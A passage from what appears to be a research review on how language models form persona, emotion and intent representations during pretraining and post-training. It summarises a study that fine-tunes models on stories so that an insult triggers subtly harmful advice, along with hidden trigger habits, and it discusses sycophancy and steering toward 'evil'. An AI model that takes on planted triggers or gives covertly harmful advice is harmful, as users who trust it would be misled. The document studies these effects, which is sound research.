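**h**′ = **h** − min(**h**·**v** − τ, 0) **v**

With τ = 5, a state that scores 2 on the axis moves up to 5, and one that scores 7 stays at 7. Applying this floor to several layers of Qwen and Llama reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that assign a dangerous persona, without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. It is more targeted than constant steering because it changes nothing when the model is already in its normal range. But these results can't show whether it restores the Assistant's values or only makes it harder for the model to play anyone else.

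Models can also fail to keep a persona when the task changes. In *R²A*, Zhang, You and colleagues (2026) wrote a prompt for an "accountable professional" who, among other things, asks for essential information when it is missing and otherwise answers directly. They paired tasks that called for opposite actions, so a model that always asked a question would pass one and fail the other. The prompt improved results on some tasks, made little difference on others and worsened results on several.

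Zhang and colleagues explain this by separating persona selection, which is working out what such a person would do, from persona realisation, which is doing it well. A model might fail at selection by not detecting that information is missing, or at realisation by detecting the gap but asking a useless question. The distinction is sensible, but we can't tell from the scores which step failed, because selection happens in a hidden state that they define mathematically but don't measure. Their results do show that a model can follow a description of a character without reliably acting as that character would.

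### Traits from characters in stories

The persona selection model implies that an assistant draws on characters in its training text. *Story Imprinting* (2026) tested whether an assistant can acquire new traits from such characters. The researchers fine-tuned post-trained models on thousands of short, artificial stories about people who help others. Each story was presented as the model's reply to a user's request for one. They then tested the models in ordinary conversations unrelated to stories.

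In one experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on 6,000 stories. In 100 of them, a helpful character is insulted and begins to give subtly harmful advice while remaining friendly. In the rest, everybody stays polite and the advice is good. After training, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user insulted it, and in none in which the user stayed polite. A model trained only on the polite stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations in which the user insulted it. The test conversations covered situations that hadn't appeared in the stories.

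Another experiment used a preference that no character put into words. The researchers kept the dialogue the same and varied only the narration. In one version, a character's fingers pause over the keyboard when someone mentions spreadsheets, though she still gives good advice. In the other, she reaches for the keyboard eagerly. Two judge models screened out any story that stated the preference openly. The researchers then had Kimi-K2.6 choose between pairs of tasks:

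| Training stories | Chose spreadsheets over emotional support | Chose logic puzzles over comforting films or books |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 38% |
| Neutral narration | 43% | 36% |
| Character likes spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Character dislikes spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

The preference also affected a choice the stories didn't cover, between logic puzzles and comforting media, but mostly in one direction. Stories about disliking spreadsheets lowered the rate of choosing puzzles by only four points compared with neutral narration.

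These results are hard to attribute to copied style. The insults and the bad advice used different words in different stories, and a model that was copying the description of a character's hesitant fingers would describe fingers, not choose a different task. The models also kept talking like an AI assistant and only rarely lapsed into the style of a story.

However, the spreadsheet result has a simpler explanation. The stories repeatedly put spreadsheets next to signs of discomfort, so the model may have learned that spreadsheets are unpleasant without attributing the dislike to anyone. Repeating the test with stories in which the person asking for help hates spreadsheets and the helper enjoys them would distinguish between the two explanations.

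Other experiments in the study mixed 4,000 stories about helpful characters with 4,000 about dismissive ones. When told not to do something, the helpful characters started talking about bees and the dismissive ones about crows. In later conversations, Kimi-K2.6 responded to the same trigger with the helpful characters' habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' about 10%. The experiments also swapped the insects and birds between the two groups, in case one was easier to learn. A system prompt that made the model dismissive reversed the preference, so the model had learned both habits and linked each to a kind of character.

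The effect also appeared in a base model. The researchers trained DeepSeek-V3.1 Base on the stories, then used sample dialogues to make it either helpful or dismissive. Each version mostly adopted the habit of the characters it resembled. The effect therefore does not require an assistant persona from post-training, but it became much weaker when the researchers diluted the stories with text more like ordinary pretraining data.

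Style could still play a part here. Helpful and dismissive characters speak differently before the trigger, and the model's polite replies resemble the helpful characters' lines. The model might have learned that talk of bees follows polite conversation and the word "don't". Another experiment removes most of this difference by using the same kind of character throughout and changing only the university on a mug, sweatshirt or diploma. GPT-4.1 adopted the habits of characters linked to elite universities 49.6% of the time, and of those linked to less prestigious ones 21.7% of the time. The test conversations didn't depend on anyone's university, and the characters' speech came from the same set of stories.

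The researchers infer that the model represents the Assistant as more like someone from an elite university. This may be a side effect of the Assistant's technical knowledge, or post-training may have favoured such a character. Another possible explanation is that "Middle Tennessee State" is a more distinctive cue than "Harvard". The model may then learn to produce the habit linked to Middle Tennessee State only when that name appears, while the habit linked to Harvard spreads more easily to conversations that mention no university. Comparing universities that are equally well known but differ in prestige would help test this explanation.

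*Story Imprinting* offers a more general explanation. Training links the habit to the kind of hidden state the model is in just after the trigger. If a conversation with the Assistant produces a similar state, the habit appears there too. This explanation doesn't require an inference about who the Assistant is. The similarity could come from a representation of character, the situation, the tone or a mixture of these.

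This explanation differs from persona selection, in which training changes the Assistant by providing evidence about it. A story about a woman who mentions bees is not evidence about an AI assistant's character, and no familiar type of person reacts to "don't" with facts about bees. Marks and colleagues could reply that a model which writes such stories treats helpful people in general as having the habit, and that the Assistant is one more helpful character. Persona selection predicts that stating outright in a story that AI assistants never share the habit should largely prevent the transfer, while a simple match between hidden states would leave much of it in place.

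## What pretraining data contribute, and when

The experiments with stories about spreadsheets and bees added a few thousand texts to models that had already learned from an enormous amount of writing. They show what new text can change, but not what the original text had taught. There is a good deal of evidence that representations of intent, emotion and persona exist before post-training, some evidence on how early in pretraining they form, and very little on which kinds of text produce them.

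### Explaining intent before and after post-training

Kwon could detect a speaker's wish for recognition by probing two base models, and Hollowell found emotion vectors in another, so some of this information must come from pretraining. To find out how much post-training adds, Yu and colleagues compared 22 models from different stages of training on AltPrag, the dataset that contains the exchange about the gym. Each item has two replies to the same remark, similar in meaning but different in manner. The model has to explain in a paragraph what the speaker of one reply intended and why someone might prefer it to the other.

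GPT-4o wrote the replies and a reference explanation for each. A pair stayed in the dataset only if all three annotators approved it, which left 650 of the original 1,298. Models are asked about each reply separately, which gives 1,300 items. GPT-4.1 then compared the models' explanations with the references and scored them out of 10. Base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged about 6, and preference-optimized models generally scored 8 or more. In direct comparisons for OLMo-2-7B, GPT-4.1 chose the preference-optimized version's explanation over the base model's 89.2% of the time.

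A base model may understand a joke and still explain it badly, because post-training teaches models to answer questions in clear paragraphs. Yu and colleagues tried to compensate by including general examples of helpful answers in every model's prompt, but a base model can still wander off the point. The reference explanations may also favour post-trained models. One includes the claim that a sarcastic reply can "strengthen rapport if both parties appreciate joking banter", which is how an AI assistant writes, and GPT-4.1 scored the models' explanations on how well they agreed with text like this. Human ratings of a sample correlated with GPT-4.1's at 0.65–0.85, but people may also give higher ratings to well-written paragraphs.

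The gains also varied with the stage of training. In comparisons judged by GPT-4.1, the base version of the largest OLMo-2 model gave better explanations than the version with only supervised fine-tuning, by 56.7% to 43.2%. The version further trained with preference optimization beat the supervised version 92.3% of the time. Much of the change is probably in how the models write, because if the scores measured only understanding of speakers, they would imply that supervised fine-tuning slightly reduced it and preference optimization increased it enormously.

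A test that needs no explanation is fairer to base models. Yu and colleagues repeated Ruis and colleagues' test of implicature, in which a model decides whether an indirect reply means yes or no. The base OLMo-2 models got 70.5–75.5% right, compared with 57.7% for base GPT-3 in the original study and 50% for guessing. Trott and colleagues found no clear advantage for post-trained models in a test of false beliefs that used only next-word probabilities. Pretraining alone evidently teaches a model quite a lot about what speakers mean.

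### Emotion before and after post-training

Sofroniew and colleagues compared the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the finished assistant by measuring the same emotion vectors in both models just before the reply. Some prompts were neutral questions and others were emotionally difficult, such as one from a user who has stopped talking to most people because only the AI "really listens".

The two models' activations correlated at 0.83 on the neutral prompts and 0.67 on the difficult ones. Squaring these correlations shows that a linear relationship between the models accounts for 69% of the variation on neutral prompts and 45% on difficult ones. Much of the pattern therefore exists before post-training, but post-training also changes it substantially, especially when the user's situation is emotionally charged.

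The researchers assumed that each vector means the same thing in both models. The correlations partly support this, since a vector whose meaning had changed would probably respond to different prompts. However, Hollowell found that some emotion vectors in a base model scored high on almost everything, and such vectors would raise the correlation without responding to the prompts.

Post-training made the vectors for "brooding", "reflective", "vulnerable", "gloomy" and "sad" more active, and those for "playful", "exuberant", "enthusiastic", "spiteful" and "obstinate" less active. Overall, the assistant moved towards less pleasant and less intense emotions. For example, when a user calls Claude basically perfect, the base model writes that it is flattered but has flaws, while the finished assistant writes that such praise makes it "a bit uncomfortable". Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that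 training may have pushed the assistant away from both flattery and hostility.

Post-training produced very similar changes on neutral and difficult prompts, with a correlation of 0.90. This general shift looks more like a new manner of speaking. If Claude had mainly learned to recognise distress, the changes should have been concentrated where users were distressed. The shift also grew larger in later layers, where the activations reflect the coming reply more than the user's message.

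All such comparisons have the problem that a recent base model may have learned from the output of earlier assistants, so its abilities may not all come from text that people wrote to each other. When asked how it felt about the possibility of Anthropic retiring it, the base model said it was an AI assistant that Anthropic had created "to be helpful, harmless, and honest". Its pretraining data presumably included text about Claude or conversations with it.

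### Persona vectors in the first 0.22% of pretraining

Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested how early in pretraining persona vectors begin to work. They took 17 checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, the first after 4.2 billion tokens and the last after 6.1 trillion. At each checkpoint, they tried to build vectors for their four traits from the model's own continuations about Alex.

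After 4.2 billion tokens, the model couldn't write coherently enough for the method to work. After 13 billion, or 0.22% of pretraining, vectors for every trait except humour could already steer the model. A cruder form of the same representation could have existed earlier without being detected, since the method needs text that a judge model can recognise as evil or rude. Random vectors, and vectors built from the same continuations with shuffled labels, had almost no effect.

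The table gives the average increase in the judge's score (out of 100) for the trait. The "earliest" vector comes from the checkpoint at 13 billion tokens, or 21 billion for humour.

| Trait | Earliest vector, on its own checkpoint | Final pretraining vector, on its own checkpoint | Earliest vector, on the finished assistant | Final pretraining vector, on the finished assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
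| Evil | +9.69 | +16.47 | +0.09 | +11.30 |
| Sycophantic | +12.14 | +16.21 | +4.71 | +7.11 |
| Impolite | +16.94 | +38.09 | +0.79 | +9.61 |
| Humorous | +1.15 | +5.25 | +0.20 | +1.15 |

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that early vectors still steer the finished assistant. That is a fair summary for sycophancy, but the earliest vector for evil has a statistically significant effect of less than a tenth of a point, and the vectors for impoliteness had no significant effect until about 3 trillion tokens, nearly halfway through pretraining. The directions that matter in the finished assistant do seem to form during pretraining, but for most of these traits that took much longer than the first 0.22% of it.

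The humour vector took effect late in pretraining, and only weakly. At 21 billion tokens, it had no significant effect. Jokes may be harder because no set of words makes a sentence funny, whereas words like "kill" and "stupid" do much to make it sound evil or rude. But the researchers also steered less strongly for humour, adding a vector 0.3 times as long as a typical hidden state, compared with 0.5 times for the other traits. They report that humour was easier to steer in a second model, Apertus-8B.

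Post-training affected how easily steering could bring out the traits. Steering with a vector from the same stage raised impoliteness by 38 points at the end of pretraining, 2.5 after supervised fine-tuning, and 21 in the finished assistant. Because the effect partly returned, supervised fine-tuning probably had not erased the trait.

### Register or character

A model that has seen 0.22% of its training text can barely write a coherent sentence, so it is unlikely to represent a character's values yet. The vector might capture only register, the language suited to a kind of situation, such as the vocabulary of crime fiction.

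Some steered examples from the checkpoint at 21 billion tokens support this. In one, the prompt asks Alex to assess a plan that is too optimistic. A sycophantic Alex would praise the plan, but in the steered text somebody tells Alex that he has "the greatest potential for achievement". The judge gave this 77 out of 100 for sycophancy, although Alex is receiving the flattery rather than giving it. An example for impoliteness contains the words "dumb" and "stupid", but in a muddled exchange where one speaker wonders whether he is dumb himself. Steering changed the vocabulary as intended but did not attach it to the right speaker. The example for evil is better. Asked how Alex would deal with business competitors, the model writes that "the only way to get rid of them is to kill them", and Alex then kills them.

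The early vectors also point in quite a different direction from the final ones, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3. Two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a cosine close to zero, so the early and final vectors are related. But most of the early vector is at right angles to the final one. If both have length 1, its component in that perpendicular direction is √(1 − 0.3²) ≈ 0.95, compared with 0.3 along the final vector.

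That something else need not be register, because the model's whole internal coding changes during training, and a representation could keep its meaning while its direction rotates. The cosine is also a poor guide to the effect of steering. The earliest vectors had 66% of the final vectors' effect on the assistant for sycophancy and less than 1% for evil. Both figures would have been about 30% if only the component along the final vector mattered and its effect were proportional to its length.

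The genre of the source text can greatly affect a persona vector. Moskvoretskii and colleagues built three vectors for evil in the fully pretrained OLMo-3, one each from descriptions of how Alex would act, dialogues in which he speaks, and short stories. The cosine similarity between any two of the vectors was below 0.5, so each must contain a good deal that is specific to its genre.

The two vectors must also have something in common, because the vector from stories raised the evil score on dialogues by 25.5 points, more than the 18.8 points from the dialogues' own vector. The vector from dialogues raised the score on stories by only 3.7 points, which was not statistically significant. By the end of pretraining, the model has some representation of evil that isn't tied to one genre, though it could still be a representation of malicious vocabulary in general. This comparison didn't cover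 the early checkpoints. If the vector from the checkpoint at 13 billion tokens worked only on the type of text it came from, that would be good evidence that the representation began as register and became more general later.

The content of the vectors also changed during pretraining. In the continuations that Moskvoretskii and colleagues used to build the evil vector, cruelty for its own sake became more common. In the continuations for the sycophancy vector, avoiding a problem by being indirect became less common. The evil vector from 0.22% of the way through pretraining therefore represents a partly different trait from the evil vector at the end.

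Another study gives a different timing. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025) measured how well directions for six emotions lined up with a model's hidden states, and found that anger looked like noise until 48% of the way through pretraining. Anger and fear became steerable earlier than surprise, disgust and sadness. The model and method differ from Moskvoretskii and colleagues', so the two results don't contradict each other, but they make it hard to name a single point in pretraining when emotion or character appears.

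When a behaviour emerges may also depend on how much its label covers. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) describes two studies of what both call sycophancy. In one, OLMo-2 began to favour an answer suggested in its prompt within a few billion tokens of pretraining. The other found that giving up a correct answer when someone merely challenges it was largely absent from base models and appeared after post-training. The earlier behaviour requires little more than copying, while the later one involves a relation between two speakers.

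### Learning from small collections of text

Yu and colleagues report that Qwen3-1.7B, pretrained on 36 trillion tokens, explained speakers' intent slightly better than the much larger OLMo-2-7B, pretrained on 4 trillion (6.48 against 6.13 out of 10). They attribute this largely to the amount of data, but the two datasets also differ in content.

Researchers have better control over very small models, which they can train from scratch. Entrants in the BabyLM Challenge train language models on at most 10 million or 100 million words, no more than a child might encounter. *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (Askari, Zarrieß and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such models had learned the principles that Grice thought cooperative speakers follow. Each of its 2,250 items has a question and two answers, one of which breaks a principle. Asked "How do you prefer your tea?", one speaker says "With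 milk" and the other says "In a cup". A model passes an item if it gives the cooperative answer a higher probability per token.

They tested four small models at each limit, along with OLMo-1B, which was trained on 3 trillion tokens. They compared the models' results with those from an older study of eight children aged about six or seven.

| Principle | Up to 10 million words | Up to 100 million words | OLMo-1B | Children |
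|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be informative | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Avoid redundant information | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Be truthful | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Be relevant | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Be polite | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.93 |

After training on 10 million words, the models were no better than guessing (0.50) at judging how much to say. Ten times as much text raised those scores by 10–12 points, and OLMo-1B did better than the children on both. More text made almost no difference to politeness scores. The highest, 0.80, came from a GPT-2 model trained on under 10 million words, and the same kind of model did slightly worse with more text.

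Askari and colleagues take the result as a sign that socially grounded norms don't emerge automatically from large-scale pretraining, but the test measures which answer a model finds more likely, not whether it can tell which is rude. To "Do you like my dress?", the polite answer is "It's pretty" and the impolite one is "I hate it". People often say they hate things online, so a model could assign the second answer a high probability even if it can identify it as rude. The children had an easier question in this respect, because the experimenters asked them to pick out the silly or funny answer.

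The truthfulness scores have the opposite problem. "I live on the moon" is improbable whatever the question, so a model can reject it without modeling a truthful speaker. Comparing the two answers' probabilities without the question would show how much each score depends on the conversation.

The type of text also matters. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) trained a small model entirely on conversations between children and their caregivers. The training text contained 10 million words in three-turn excerpts, with each turn labelled by speaker. In one excerpt, a child says "all gone", the mother asks where the kitty is, and the child says "all gone" again.

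The researchers then gave the model a caregiver's remark with two replies, the child's actual reply and something a child had said in another conversation. The replies were equally long, and the actual one shared no words with the remark. The model picked the actual reply 64.3% of the time, compared with 58.1% for a second model whose training text was about 30% speech to children and the rest a broader mix. On a standard grammar test, the first model scored 56% and the second scored 72%.

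An advantage of six points is modest for a model trained only on conversations of this kind. It might also come from matching topics, since a reply about food fits a remark about the grocery store whether or not the model represents what the mother wanted to know. Further training to prefer real replies over random ones raised the score to 68.4%. When a larger language model wrote the good replies, the score rose only to 64.9%. Real children's replies may contain information about conversation that invented ones lack, or they may just be more similar to the test.

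### Leaving out a genre

Training the same model on different genres, then testing it on intent and tone, would show more directly which texts teach these properties. *Register Always Matters* (2025) sorted web text by register and trained a separate model on each type, with up to 100 billion tokens, but did not test the models on intent or tone. Opinionated text produced some of the better models, while online discussion, spoken language and news did poorly. No single main register did as well as the full mixture, though one hybrid category, which combined instructions and information, did better than the mixture.

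These rankings come from general benchmarks, and the study didn't test implicature, emotion or what speakers want. Online discussion could be a poor source of the knowledge those benchmarks require and still be the best source of information about how people take each other's remarks.

*When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) comes closer to testing non-literal meaning. The researchers gave nine models further pretraining on 30 million tokens of Québec French, either all formal or all informal. Grammar scores changed by at most 4.8%. Register had more effect on understanding of Québec expressions, with models trained on formal text scoring 5.3 points higher on average. Informal text made eight of the nine models worse at Québec expressions and all nine better at the equivalent expressions in standard French.

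This is a reason not to assume that a model learns a social skill from the genre where people most obviously practise it, since one might have guessed that people use regional expressions mostly in casual writing. But knowing an idiom is mostly a matter of vocabulary, and nobody appears to have published a comparison of how models that differ only in their training genres handle tone, emotion and communicative intent.

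### Writing a persona into the pretraining text

Minder and colleagues added comments to the pretraining text. They wrote a constitution, a list of values for an assistant to hold, and had a language model comment on documents in light of those values. The comments are in the first person, average 53 tokens and appear at a random point in the document. The researchers added them to every document that a classifier had rated harmful and to an equal amount of harmless text, about 10% of documents in total. The comments made up only about half a percent of the training tokens.

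The main experiment used models with 3 billion parameters, each pretrained on 500 billion tokens. One model was trained on the comments throughout pretraining, another only in the last stage, and a third not at all. The first two were trained to predict exactly the same tokens, so the main difference between them is when the comments appeared. All the models then had the same post-training, on conversations in which the assistant expresses the same values.

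The researchers tested the models on moral dilemmas that the training text hadn't covered. In one, an AI system discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug, and has to choose between reporting them and hiding them so that patients can keep the drug. The model trained on the comments throughout chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the one trained on them late, and 18 points less often than the one trained without them. It also ranked truthfulness and justice as its highest values, while the other two ranked learning and creativity highest. In a smaller experiment with 1.7-billion-parameter models and 100 billion tokens, the same advantages were only about 4 and 2 points.

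Training on the comments late was enough for some purposes. It protected models against attempts to trick them into harmful replies at least as well as training on the comments from the start. Refusing a harmful request may require only a habit that post-training can strengthen, while choosing between truthfulness and a patient's welfare depends on something the model has to learn earlier or in more varied contexts.

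The smaller models also help separate the effect of who is speaking from the effect of the vocabulary. When the comments were in the third person or were summaries of the document, the models followed the constitution barely better than a model trained without comments. So it may matter that someone in the text holds the values and expresses them as their own. But the assistant's replies in post-training also contained first-person reflections, so the first-person comments may have worked because they matched the later format. This is plausible because, in the larger model, the gain on the dilemmas appeared only when the style of post-training matched that of the comments.

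To test whether anything carries over from pretraining that post-training never mentions, they also removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model trained on the comments from the start still cited that article 21% as often as it would have with those examples included. The model trained without comments never cited it, since nothing in its training mentioned the article. Knowledge of the article clearly carried over from pretraining, though a model can cite an article without being guided by it.

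The study changes the data and keeps almost everything else the same, so it is the best causal evidence that pretraining text can shape an assistant's character. It is weaker evidence about ordinary text, because its fifty million comments state the speaker's values outright, whereas most writers leave theirs for the reader to infer. The design is close to Andreas's suggestion of annotating some documents with their authors' beliefs and goals, except that the comments give a reader's opinion of the document. A proper test of his suggestion would use notes on what the author was trying to do, then test the model on communicative intent.

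### Tracing behaviour to documents

One could also work back from a finished model's behaviour to the texts that caused it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) took a step towards this for sycophancy. It identified a steering direction that made models more sycophantic, then measured how strongly the training data for each stage activated it. Individual examples from supervised fine-tuning were about as sycophantic by this measure as those from preference optimization, so preference data may be less responsible for sycophancy than is usually assumed.

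A high score means that the finished model represents a text as sycophantic. Testing whether the text made the model sycophantic would require retraining the model without it. The comparison also covers whole stages, not single documents. No published work appears to trace how a model handles tone, emotion or intent to particular documents in its pretraining text. Doing so may not be feasible soon, because the text runs to trillions of tokens and has no labels.

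Sap and colleagues argued that most text teaches little about other minds because it leaves out how the audience reacted. Researchers could test this by training two small models, one on forum threads and the other on the same threads with the replies shuffled among posts on the same topic. Both would train on the same words in the same register, but only the first could learn how people reacted to each remark. If the first model was then better at predicting what a speaker wanted, the improvement would have to come from seeing remarks paired with the reactions to them.
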